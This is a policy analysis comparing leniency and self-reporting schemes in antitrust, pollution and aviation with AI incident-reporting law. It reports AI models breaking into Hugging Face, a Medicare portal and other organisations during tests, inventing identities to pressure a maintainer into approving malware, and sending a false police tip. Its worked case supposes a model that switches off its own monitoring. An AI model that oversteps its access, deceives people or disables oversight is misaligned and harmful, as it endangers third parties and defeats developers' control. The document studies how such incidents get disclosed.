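| No law against cartels | 96% |
| Fines, with no discount for reporting | 58% |
| Fines, but a lone informer pays nothing | 26% |
| Fines, and a lone informer receives the other player's fine | 23% |

Leniency had less effect on prices. Prices were lower on average than with fines alone, but no lower than with no law, because the cartels that still formed were more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when informers received a reward. Some players then formed cartels mainly to report their partner and collect the reward, the kind of abuse Arlen and Kraakman had warned about.

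The players in this experiment could exchange only proposed prices. *The leniency rule revisited*, from the Berlin School of Economics, reports another experiment in which players could communicate freely and fines depended on evidence from their messages and prices. Leniency had no significant effect on cartels or prices in that experiment. Real managers can also talk freely, so leniency may deter cartels less than the first experiment suggests. But laboratory experiments can't threaten players with prison, and avoiding prison is a large part of the incentive to confess in the United States.

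### Why did applications fall?

Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). They have partly recovered since. A wider group of authorities received 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025), but the number fell by 20% in 2024. The OECD's yearly changes, which exclude the United States, imply that applications in 2024 were still about 37% below their 2015 level. JD Supra describes a fall in the United States over several years before the 2022 revision.

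Private lawsuits, which leniency does not prevent, are one possible cause. If damages in the example rose from $30 million to $60 million for each firm, A would report only if it thought B was more than 36% likely to report, up from 7%. American law lessens this problem. Customers can normally claim three times their loss, but since 2004 a firm with leniency pays only the actual loss it caused if it helps the claimants.

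In an experiment by Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues (2023), *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity*, the prospect of damages led to fewer cartels, but those that formed were more stable. Protecting the informer from damages as well as the fine avoided the added stability. However, this protection would leave victims with less money unless the other cartel members paid the informer's share.

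The international figures do not show whether lawsuits caused the fall in leniency applications. Competition Policy International (2022) notes that applications fell faster in several places that had recently made private claims easier, but they fell just as steeply in the United States, which has long allowed such claims. The OECD's other possible explanations include that deterrence worked and that authorities came to rely on confessions and stopped looking for cartels themselves. The pandemic also stopped inspectors from making surprise visits, and applications fell by 46% in 2020.

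Rewards for informants may also reduce the number of firms that can qualify for leniency. Pillsbury's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* warns that a firm can lose the most protective form of leniency if an employee reports the conduct before the firm applies.

### Pollution: find it, report it, fix it

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, a firm does not have to be first. The EPA divides a civil penalty into the money the firm saved by breaking the rule and a punitive part that reflects how serious the violation was. It waives the whole punitive part if the firm:

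- discovers the violation through an audit or a compliance management system, and not through monitoring that the law already requires;
- reports it within 21 days, before an inspector or a member of the public is likely to find it;
- normally corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent it from happening again.

A firm that discovers the violation in another way, but meets the other conditions, gets 75% off the punitive part of the penalty. The EPA does not normally recommend criminal charges against a firm that reports in good faith. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and repeated violations at the same site.

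Suppose a plant saved $50,000 by operating without a permit, and the punitive part of the penalty would be $200,000. If an inspector finds the violation, the plant pays $250,000. If the plant's own audit finds it and the plant reports it, the plant pays at most $50,000. Ignoring the cost of the audit and the permit, reporting is cheaper if the chance of an inspector finding the violation is above 20%. If a manager found it by accident and the plant reported it, the plant would pay $100,000, and that chance would have to be above 40% for reporting to be cheaper. Unlike a fixed discount for confession, the policy therefore rewards firms for looking for violations as well as for reporting them.

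*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) analyzed disclosures under the policy and found that plants were more likely to report violations if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure. Plants with immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed were also more likely to report. These results fit the reporting threshold, since an inspection may convince managers that another is coming, and immunity makes reporting less risky. But an inspection may also teach managers about rules they did not know they were breaking. Under either explanation, the study supports combining inspections with leniency.

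In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the same researchers found that regulators treated a disclosure as a sign that a firm was policing itself well and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. Firms that disclosed violations and also committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance, so regulators seem to have been right, on average, to trust them. These firms may already have been planning to improve, so the study cannot show that disclosure alone caused the change.

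Many disclosures have concerned paperwork, such as failing to report the chemicals stored at a site. Chemical reports can be useful because fire crews need to know what is in a burning building. But a regulator that inspects a firm less often because it disclosed a late form may miss a more serious violation.

### Aviation: reporting mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

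The first flight was a precursor event, one that caused no serious harm but could have. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports of such events. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the system since 1976.

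A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant fills out a form describing what happened. NASA's analysts remove details that could identify the reporter and send back the name section of the form as a receipt. They add the anonymous account to a public database and alert the FAA or others if it reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart.

The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone, except for reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA does not make anonymous. If the FAA learns of a mistake from another source, it may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person can show that they reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows incompetence. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

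A pilot who reports loses little more than the time it takes to fill in the form, so reporting is worthwhile even if the risk of being caught is tiny. This helps explain why NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976.

Report counts do not measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary and some people may report mainly to protect themselves. It is also hard to measure how many accidents the system has prevented. Airline deaths in the United States have fallen greatly since the 1970s, but airlines also improved their training and installed equipment that warns of high ground and nearby aircraft. The best evidence for the system is the hazards that people have corrected after reading the reports.

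### Southwest Airlines and the limits of trust

Since 1990, airlines have had a separate programme for reporting their own violations to the FAA. An airline must report the violation before the FAA learns of it from another source, stop it immediately and agree on a lasting correction. The violation must also be inadvertent and must not cast doubt on the airline's fitness to operate. The FAA then closes the case with a letter instead of a fine.

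In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 Boeing 737s. The airline said it had stopped the violation, but the planes made 1,451 more flights over about a week before it had inspected them all. The FAA supervisor who oversaw Southwest's maintenance knew this and accepted the disclosure anyway. The inspections found cracks in several of the planes.

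Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008. By then the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million. Disclosure failed to protect the airline only because the inspectors bypassed their supervisor.

The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2008 that the FAA office overseeing Southwest had become too close to the airline and relied too heavily on its disclosures. In 2009 he criticised a related programme, in which airline employees report mistakes to a committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA. Weak guidance had let some committees accept cases that should not have qualified, and he warned that employees could come to see the programme as an amnesty. A further review in 2014 found that the FAA still did not make sure airlines had identified the root causes of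 the violations they disclosed, and that it made little use of the reports to find wider risks.

The failure at Southwest was in checking that the danger had ended. A firm that reports a past bribe can hand over the evidence and leave prosecutors to judge it, but an airline that reports a missed inspection may still be endangering passengers. Waiving the airline's penalty is safe only if someone confirms that it no longer is, and an inspector who depends on the airline's goodwill for information may be reluctant to check.

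| Scheme | What people report | Who receives it | What the authority forgives | What happens to those who stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust leniency | Price-fixing, bid-rigging and market division | Antitrust Division | Criminal charges, for the first firm and its cooperating staff | Another member may report first, leaving them exposed to fines, prison and triple damages |
| EPA Audit Policy | Environmental violations that a firm finds and corrects | EPA | All or 75% of the punitive part of the penalty | They pay the full penalty if an inspector finds the violation |
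| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Precursor events and unintended mistakes | NASA, which removes names | Fine or licence suspension, but not the finding of a violation | They may face a fine or suspension if the FAA finds out |
| FAA voluntary disclosure | An airline's own unintended violations | FAA | The civil fine | The airline may be fined if the FAA or a whistleblower exposes the violation |

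## What must AI developers disclose, and what have they disclosed so far?

American state laws require AI developers to report very few precursor events, which are harmless mistakes like those pilots report to NASA. California, New York and Illinois mostly require a report only after an AI model has contributed to death or injury. European Union law covers more, but its limits are untested. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. California officials said the best-known case fell below the state's reporting threshold.

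### What counts as a critical safety incident?

The state laws apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

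- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

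The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same list. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

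Deception is the only item on the list that can make a harmless event reportable. The United Airlines crew that narrowly missed a mountain in 1974 would have had nothing to report under rules like these, because nobody was hurt. A developer that discovered a thief had copied its most dangerous model would not have to tell California unless the theft led to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

### Deadlines and fines in the United States

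California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and the others start a year later. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Its duty to report incidents begins in January 2027, but its audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Reporting duty starts | Normal deadline | Who receives the report |
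|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |

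In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Incident reports can be very short. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Illinois requires much the same information. New York's office can adopt rules requiring more, including information about what happened after an incident.

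The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised totals. Reporting is therefore less damaging for a developer, since competitors and customers need not find out. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a particular developer has reported anything.

In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fine depends on how serious the violation was, and neither law specifies a lower fine for a developer that reports late.

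These fines are too small to make much difference to a large company's decision about whether to report an incident. If reporting would cost a developer $25 million in investigations, new controls and lost business, a $1 million fine would not make it worthwhile, even if the state were certain to find out. The developer would need some other reason to report, such as avoiding the damage to its reputation if someone else exposed the incident.

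A developer that keeps few records of what its models do, or rarely checks them, will discover fewer incidents that it has to report. Arlen and Kraakman found the same problem with monitoring employees.

Some other rules reduce this problem. Large developers must send the states summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. California prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. It also requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously within the company. From 2028, the Illinois law requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. None of these rules offers the employee a share of the fine, as the SEC's whistleblower program does.

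### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. They must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is much broader than the American one. One death is enough, and property damage does not have to reach $1 billion. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* says the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI may cause the harm indirectly, for example by giving bad advice that someone follows.

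The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that turns "without undue delay" into fixed limits. A developer that signs it must send an initial report within:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

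The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. Article 55 still binds developers that have not signed.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. If reporting cost it €25 million, and it expected the maximum fine if its silence were discovered, reporting would cost less on average whenever the chance of discovery exceeded about 4%.

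The Commission is unlikely to start with the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could do more damage than a fine. The AI Office has also opened an anonymous inbox where engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report AI developers, which makes it riskier for developers to stay silent.

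### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

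Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report this. Nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. They examine each of its conditions:

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and it was not publicly known in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
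- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** This condition was arguably met. OpenAI was running a test, but it had designed the test to measure hacking skills in an isolated environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

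California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. California's was the only one of the three laws in force at the time. Its wording could support the opposite conclusion. The definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach appears to have involved both. A model's behavior can also show that a catastrophe has become more likely without causing one.

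Arnold and Llerena criticise the law for making developers answer difficult questions before they report. It may take an investigation to establish whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They would require developers to report unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even if no harm followed.

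*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable in Europe but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The code's five-day limit for reporting cyberattacks fits this case well, but a breach that did little damage might not count as serious harm to property under the Act itself.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers testing at all. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. The Commission could argue that a test stops being exempt once the model attacks a real company, while OpenAI could reply that it never intended a real-world test. If the developers' reading prevails, the Act may not cover the period when companies test their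 newest models with the fewest safeguards.

GovAI points out that even when the EU requires a report, it does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they have learned with the rest of the industry.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It said so publicly the next day, in a summary. More detail followed on 26 August, when OpenAI published the technical report and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own investigation.

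Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked into three organisations during security tests. It found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, so a company that did no such review would probably have missed them. Anthropic said it had contacted the organisations, but it did not name them publicly.

Six days later Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test conducted by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security. A spokesperson for Irregular said the cause was a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Irregular had also run the tests in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. Google confirmed those breaches only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

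An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made this public on 24 September, after a call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said nobody had accessed personal information.

The table relies mainly on the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The second column gives the latest date by which the company must have known, except in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI itself gave the date.

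| Incident | Developer knew | Who spoke first | Developer's own disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 21 July | Reported EU information request |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal, 18 June | By 24 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | Statement in response | Prime minister criticises the delay |
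| Anthropic models breach three organisations | By 30 July | Anthropic | 30 July | Reported EU information request |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies, May | By 18 September | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry | 18 September | No official action listed by the Associated Press |
| Meta's model breaches another company | By 5 August | Meta | 5 August | No official action listed by the Associated Press |

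On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including the SEC's, but that it had found no evidence of a compromise. The same day Transluce, a research group, reported that agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Three days later Transluce reported failed attempts in May and June to hack Canada's national library and archives. It could not confidently link those to OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the findings.

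Anthropic disclosed two more incidents in October. In July one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. During the summer, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, another model had invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malware.

Anthropic disclosed the false tip 12 weeks after the incident, and the Medicare breach became public after 14 weeks. Google took almost four months or more. These delays do not show that any company missed a legal deadline, because the deadlines run from discovery and most of the incidents probably fell below the American threshold.

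### Company filings

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, also have the disclosure duties of listed companies. One study looked for 307 recorded AI incidents in US companies' filings and found that the filings specifically disclosed only seven, or about 2%. The low rate does not prove that the companies broke the law, since many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors.

### Did the companies that spoke first fare better?

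OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed on 14 October that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the recipients. Euronews describes the Commission as investigating both companies, though a request for information is not a finding that either broke the law.

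The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating AI developers. An official confirmed this on 30 September, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If so, the disclosure cannot have caused the inquiry.

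Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that companies offering information voluntarily would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The European response partly fits that prediction. Anthropic found and announced its own incidents, yet it reportedly received the same kind of request as OpenAI, whose victim had spoken publicly before the company did. Euronews did not name Google, which had waited for a newspaper to ask before disclosing.

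There are other explanations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents became public in July, so the AI Office had more time to examine them than Google's. The Hugging Face breach was also unusually serious. Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so Google may have received one too.

Albanese also publicly complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Medicare breach. OpenAI faced no such complaint from a head of government over Hugging Face, where it had named itself within a day of identifying its agents.

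The table's five cases, from four companies, are far too few to show whether developers benefit from disclosure, and the Associated Press lists no fine in any of them up to 24 October. The comparison leaves out any developer that kept an incident quiet and escaped notice, a gap that also weakens the studies of foreign bribery. Australia's prime minister, Transluce and the Wall Street Journal revealed several incidents before the developers did, so silence carries some risk, but nobody knows how many other incidents remain hidden.

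## Could similar incentives bring AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour?

Leniency could persuade some AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, but probably only if outsiders were likely to find out anyway. A company that paid a bribe can hope to escape punishment by reporting it, but a developer whose unreleased model misbehaves may face no punishment, and its own staff may be the only people who know. Current proposals would protect developers that report, require reports of events that caused no harm, give auditors more access or pay informants.

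### Is there an offence to forgive?

Regulators can normally offer leniency only when someone has broken a rule. Price-fixing is a crime, and a pilot who flies at the wrong height can lose a licence. But when a model switches off its own monitoring software during training, its developer has usually broken no law. Hacking laws may not apply even when a model enters someone else's computer, because they generally punish people who intended the access, and the developer can say that nobody did.

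Legislators could make it an offence to hide such events, which would create a penalty to waive for developers that come forward. OpenAI has asked Congress to impose a similar duty by requiring written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

The government can also delay a release, which hurts a developer even if it has committed no offence. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. A developer that expects such a delay if it reports dangerous behaviour has good reason to keep quiet. If the government published its criteria and promised faster decisions to developers that report, it could use the same power to reward disclosure.

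### How would anyone find out?

A bribe leaves evidence with the person who took it, the bank and sometimes the auditors, but if a model misbehaves inside its developer's own systems, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs. Outsiders are more likely to notice if the model reaches someone else's computer. GovAI notes that researchers and breached companies exposed some of the 2026 incidents.

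Even when a model affects outsiders, its developer may not know. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in May and August 2026, one of Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. But it took until late September to detect a false tip that another model had sent the Philadelphia police in July.

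### Could an authority define and judge the event?

In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if an attacker was the main cause, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The guidance also covers precursor events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

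Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. The definition is therefore far broader than California's, but engineers could still disagree about what "significant" means. A model that disables its monitor would surely qualify, but one that opens a single forbidden file to finish a task faster might not. Bribery has difficult cases too, but American courts have been deciding them since the 1970s.

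The authority would also have to judge whether the model might do the same thing again, whether the developer's fix works and whether the report leaves anything out. The FAA supervisor who accepted Southwest's disclosure could have checked whether the airline had grounded its planes. An agency without AI specialists might be unable to make the equivalent check.

Independent auditors could help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The researchers think the best current audits reach only the lowest level and that the top two are not yet feasible. An authority that granted leniency based on an audit today would therefore still rely largely on what the developer had told the auditor.

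### Who gains from a confession?

A candid report may explain what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Few people would have a reason to sue over a harmless event, but if the model later injured someone, the report could show that the developer had known of the danger.

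Competitors might use a developer's report to win customers or learn what its model can do, and attackers might copy the method it describes. By contrast, publishing the facts of a bribery case is unlikely to teach anyone a new method.

A paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto suggests removing developers' names from damaging reports, according to IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which one was involved.

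### A worked case

Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model sometimes switches off its monitoring software to finish a task. Nobody outside the company has noticed, and the developer concludes that no law requires a report. It will fix the problem either way, so the cost of the fix does not affect its decision about whether to report.

Reporting would cost the developer $60 million. Of this, $35 million comes from delaying the release, $10 million from the investigation and the agency's questions, $10 million from lost customers, and $5 million from lawsuits and penalties. If the developer stayed silent and someone exposed the problem, it would lose the same $60 million plus another $140 million for having hidden the problem, a total of $200 million. The reporting threshold is therefore a 30% chance of exposure, above which silence costs more on average than reporting.

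If the chance of detection is only 5%, staying silent costs $10 million on average. The table shows what happens when an authority changes one thing at a time. All figures are illustrative.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60m | $10m | Silence |
| Developers that report face no lawsuits or penalties | $55m | $10m | Silence |
| The authority keeps reports confidential, so no customers leave | $50m | $10m | Silence |
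| A report never delays a release | $25m | $10m | Silence |
| All three kinds of leniency together | $10m | $10m | No difference |
| A $600m fine for hiding the behaviour | $60m | $40m | Silence |
| The chance of detection rises to 40% | $60m | $80m | Reporting |

Better detection has the largest effect on the decision, and it is the only change in the table that makes reporting cheaper than silence. Protection from lawsuits matters least because the model hurt nobody. A large enough fine would also make reporting cheaper, but at a 5% chance of detection the total loss would have to exceed $1.2 billion.

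Ending the delay would help more than any other form of leniency, but it would also be the most dangerous, because an authority may have good reason to delay a model that switches off its monitor. Promising to decide quickly would be safer than promising never to intervene.

The cost of delay is also the hardest figure to estimate. If a delay cost $150 million instead of $35 million, regardless of how the authority learned of the problem, the threshold would rise from 30% to about 56%.

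In one respect, disclosure is easier for AI developers than for firms that have paid bribes, because no executive need have committed a crime. The people deciding whether to report therefore have less to fear for themselves, though they may still worry about their jobs or their shares in the company.

### Why a developer might not look

Suppose instead that the developer in the example has not found the behaviour and must decide whether to search its logs. The search costs $5 million and has an even chance of revealing something the developer would then have to report. Since reporting costs $60 million, searching costs $35 million on average ($5 million plus half of $60 million).

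A developer that didn't search for the behaviour will probably lose less if someone else exposes it than a company that knew and kept quiet. Suppose it loses $100 million. With an even chance that the behaviour exists and a 40% chance of detection if it does, not searching costs only $20 million on average. A detection rate just high enough to persuade a developer to report behaviour it knows about would therefore not persuade it to search for behaviour it doesn't.

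The problem is worse for AI developers than for firms investigating bribery. A search for bribes can reveal only bribes that someone paid, but testing a model harder may provoke behaviour that would never otherwise have occurred, so each extra test could create another event to report. California's exemption for deception in tests designed to provoke it reduces this problem, but it also keeps some useful warnings from the state.

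The authority could impose the same penalty on a developer that did not look as on one that hid what it found. In the example, not looking would then cost $40 million on average, so the search would be worthwhile. But if the chance of finding anything were only one in ten, searching would cost $11 million on average and not looking $8 million, so the developer would not search. If leniency reduced the cost of reporting to $10 million, searching would cost $6 million on average, and the developer would look.

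Developers have other reasons to look for faults, since they want to find them before their customers do. OpenAI has committed to monitoring the full record of its models' actions, according to The Next Web. A law could also require developers to keep such records, so they could not avoid reporting by destroying the evidence or never creating it. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, and the federal guidance calls for logs that are hard to tamper with.

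### Safe harbours

GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Kolt's paper, as IAPS summarises it, proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith safety research and auditing if auditors follow established best practices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, also favours safe harbours for outside evaluators. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) explains that independent researchers who test AI models have no legal protection, so many do not report the flaws they find.

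Protecting developers reduces what they lose by reporting, while protecting auditors and researchers makes detection more likely. In the worked case, protecting auditors and researchers would do more good.

The main danger is that a safe harbour could protect negligent developers. A developer might report a dangerous behaviour, release the model anyway and claim protection when someone was hurt. The victims might then have nobody to sue, the kind of "liability gap" that Brundage and colleagues want to avoid. An earlier version of California's SB 813 carried a similar risk because it might have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

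A narrower safe harbour could waive the penalty for the event and stop plaintiffs using the report as evidence. Victims could still sue over any harm and prove their case with other evidence. The developer would have to prove that it had fixed the problem, as a polluter must under the EPA's Audit Policy. Victims would still be worse off than if they could use the report in court, but without a safe harbour the report might not exist.

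### Should the same body learn and punish?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting schemes in nine safety-critical industries, including nuclear power, aviation and medicines. It identifies seven choices that anyone designing a scheme has to make. The table applies them to California's law, SB 53, and to an industry proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

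| Design choice | California's SB 53 | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Frontier developers, to a state office | Members, to the exchange |
| Type of incident | Safety and security | Security |
| How far the danger has gone | Mostly actual harm | Harm and some precursor events |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Confidential at first, with a public report when appropriate |
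| What happens next | The state publishes anonymised totals | The exchange looks for recurring failures and recommends controls |

Wei and Heim argue that one scheme can rarely serve both learning and accountability. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. A country may therefore need separate schemes, as the United States has in aviation.

They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of sources. One study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. If cloud providers, customers and victims could all report AI incidents, a developer that did not report one would be more likely to be found out.

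The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also wants to separate the two goals. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report to the government. The Forum also thinks voluntary channels generally suit precursor events better than mandatory ones.

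That argument is sound for the exchange of technical warnings, but it comes from representatives of the companies that a mandate would bind. If reporting precursor events were always voluntary, outsiders could not tell whether a developer was sharing the worrying ones. Regulators could require a short notice of serious precursor events and still protect the fuller discussions among engineers.

The SAFE draft shows what a purely voluntary scheme might look like. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat developed it, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on it in August. Members would report when an AI system entered another organisation's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected something was wrong. According to Axios' *Tech companies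 propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would:

- notify affected organisations as soon as possible;
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate;
- describe its repairs within 90 days.

The draft removes one likely excuse. A developer would have to report even if its model believed that the target was a simulation.

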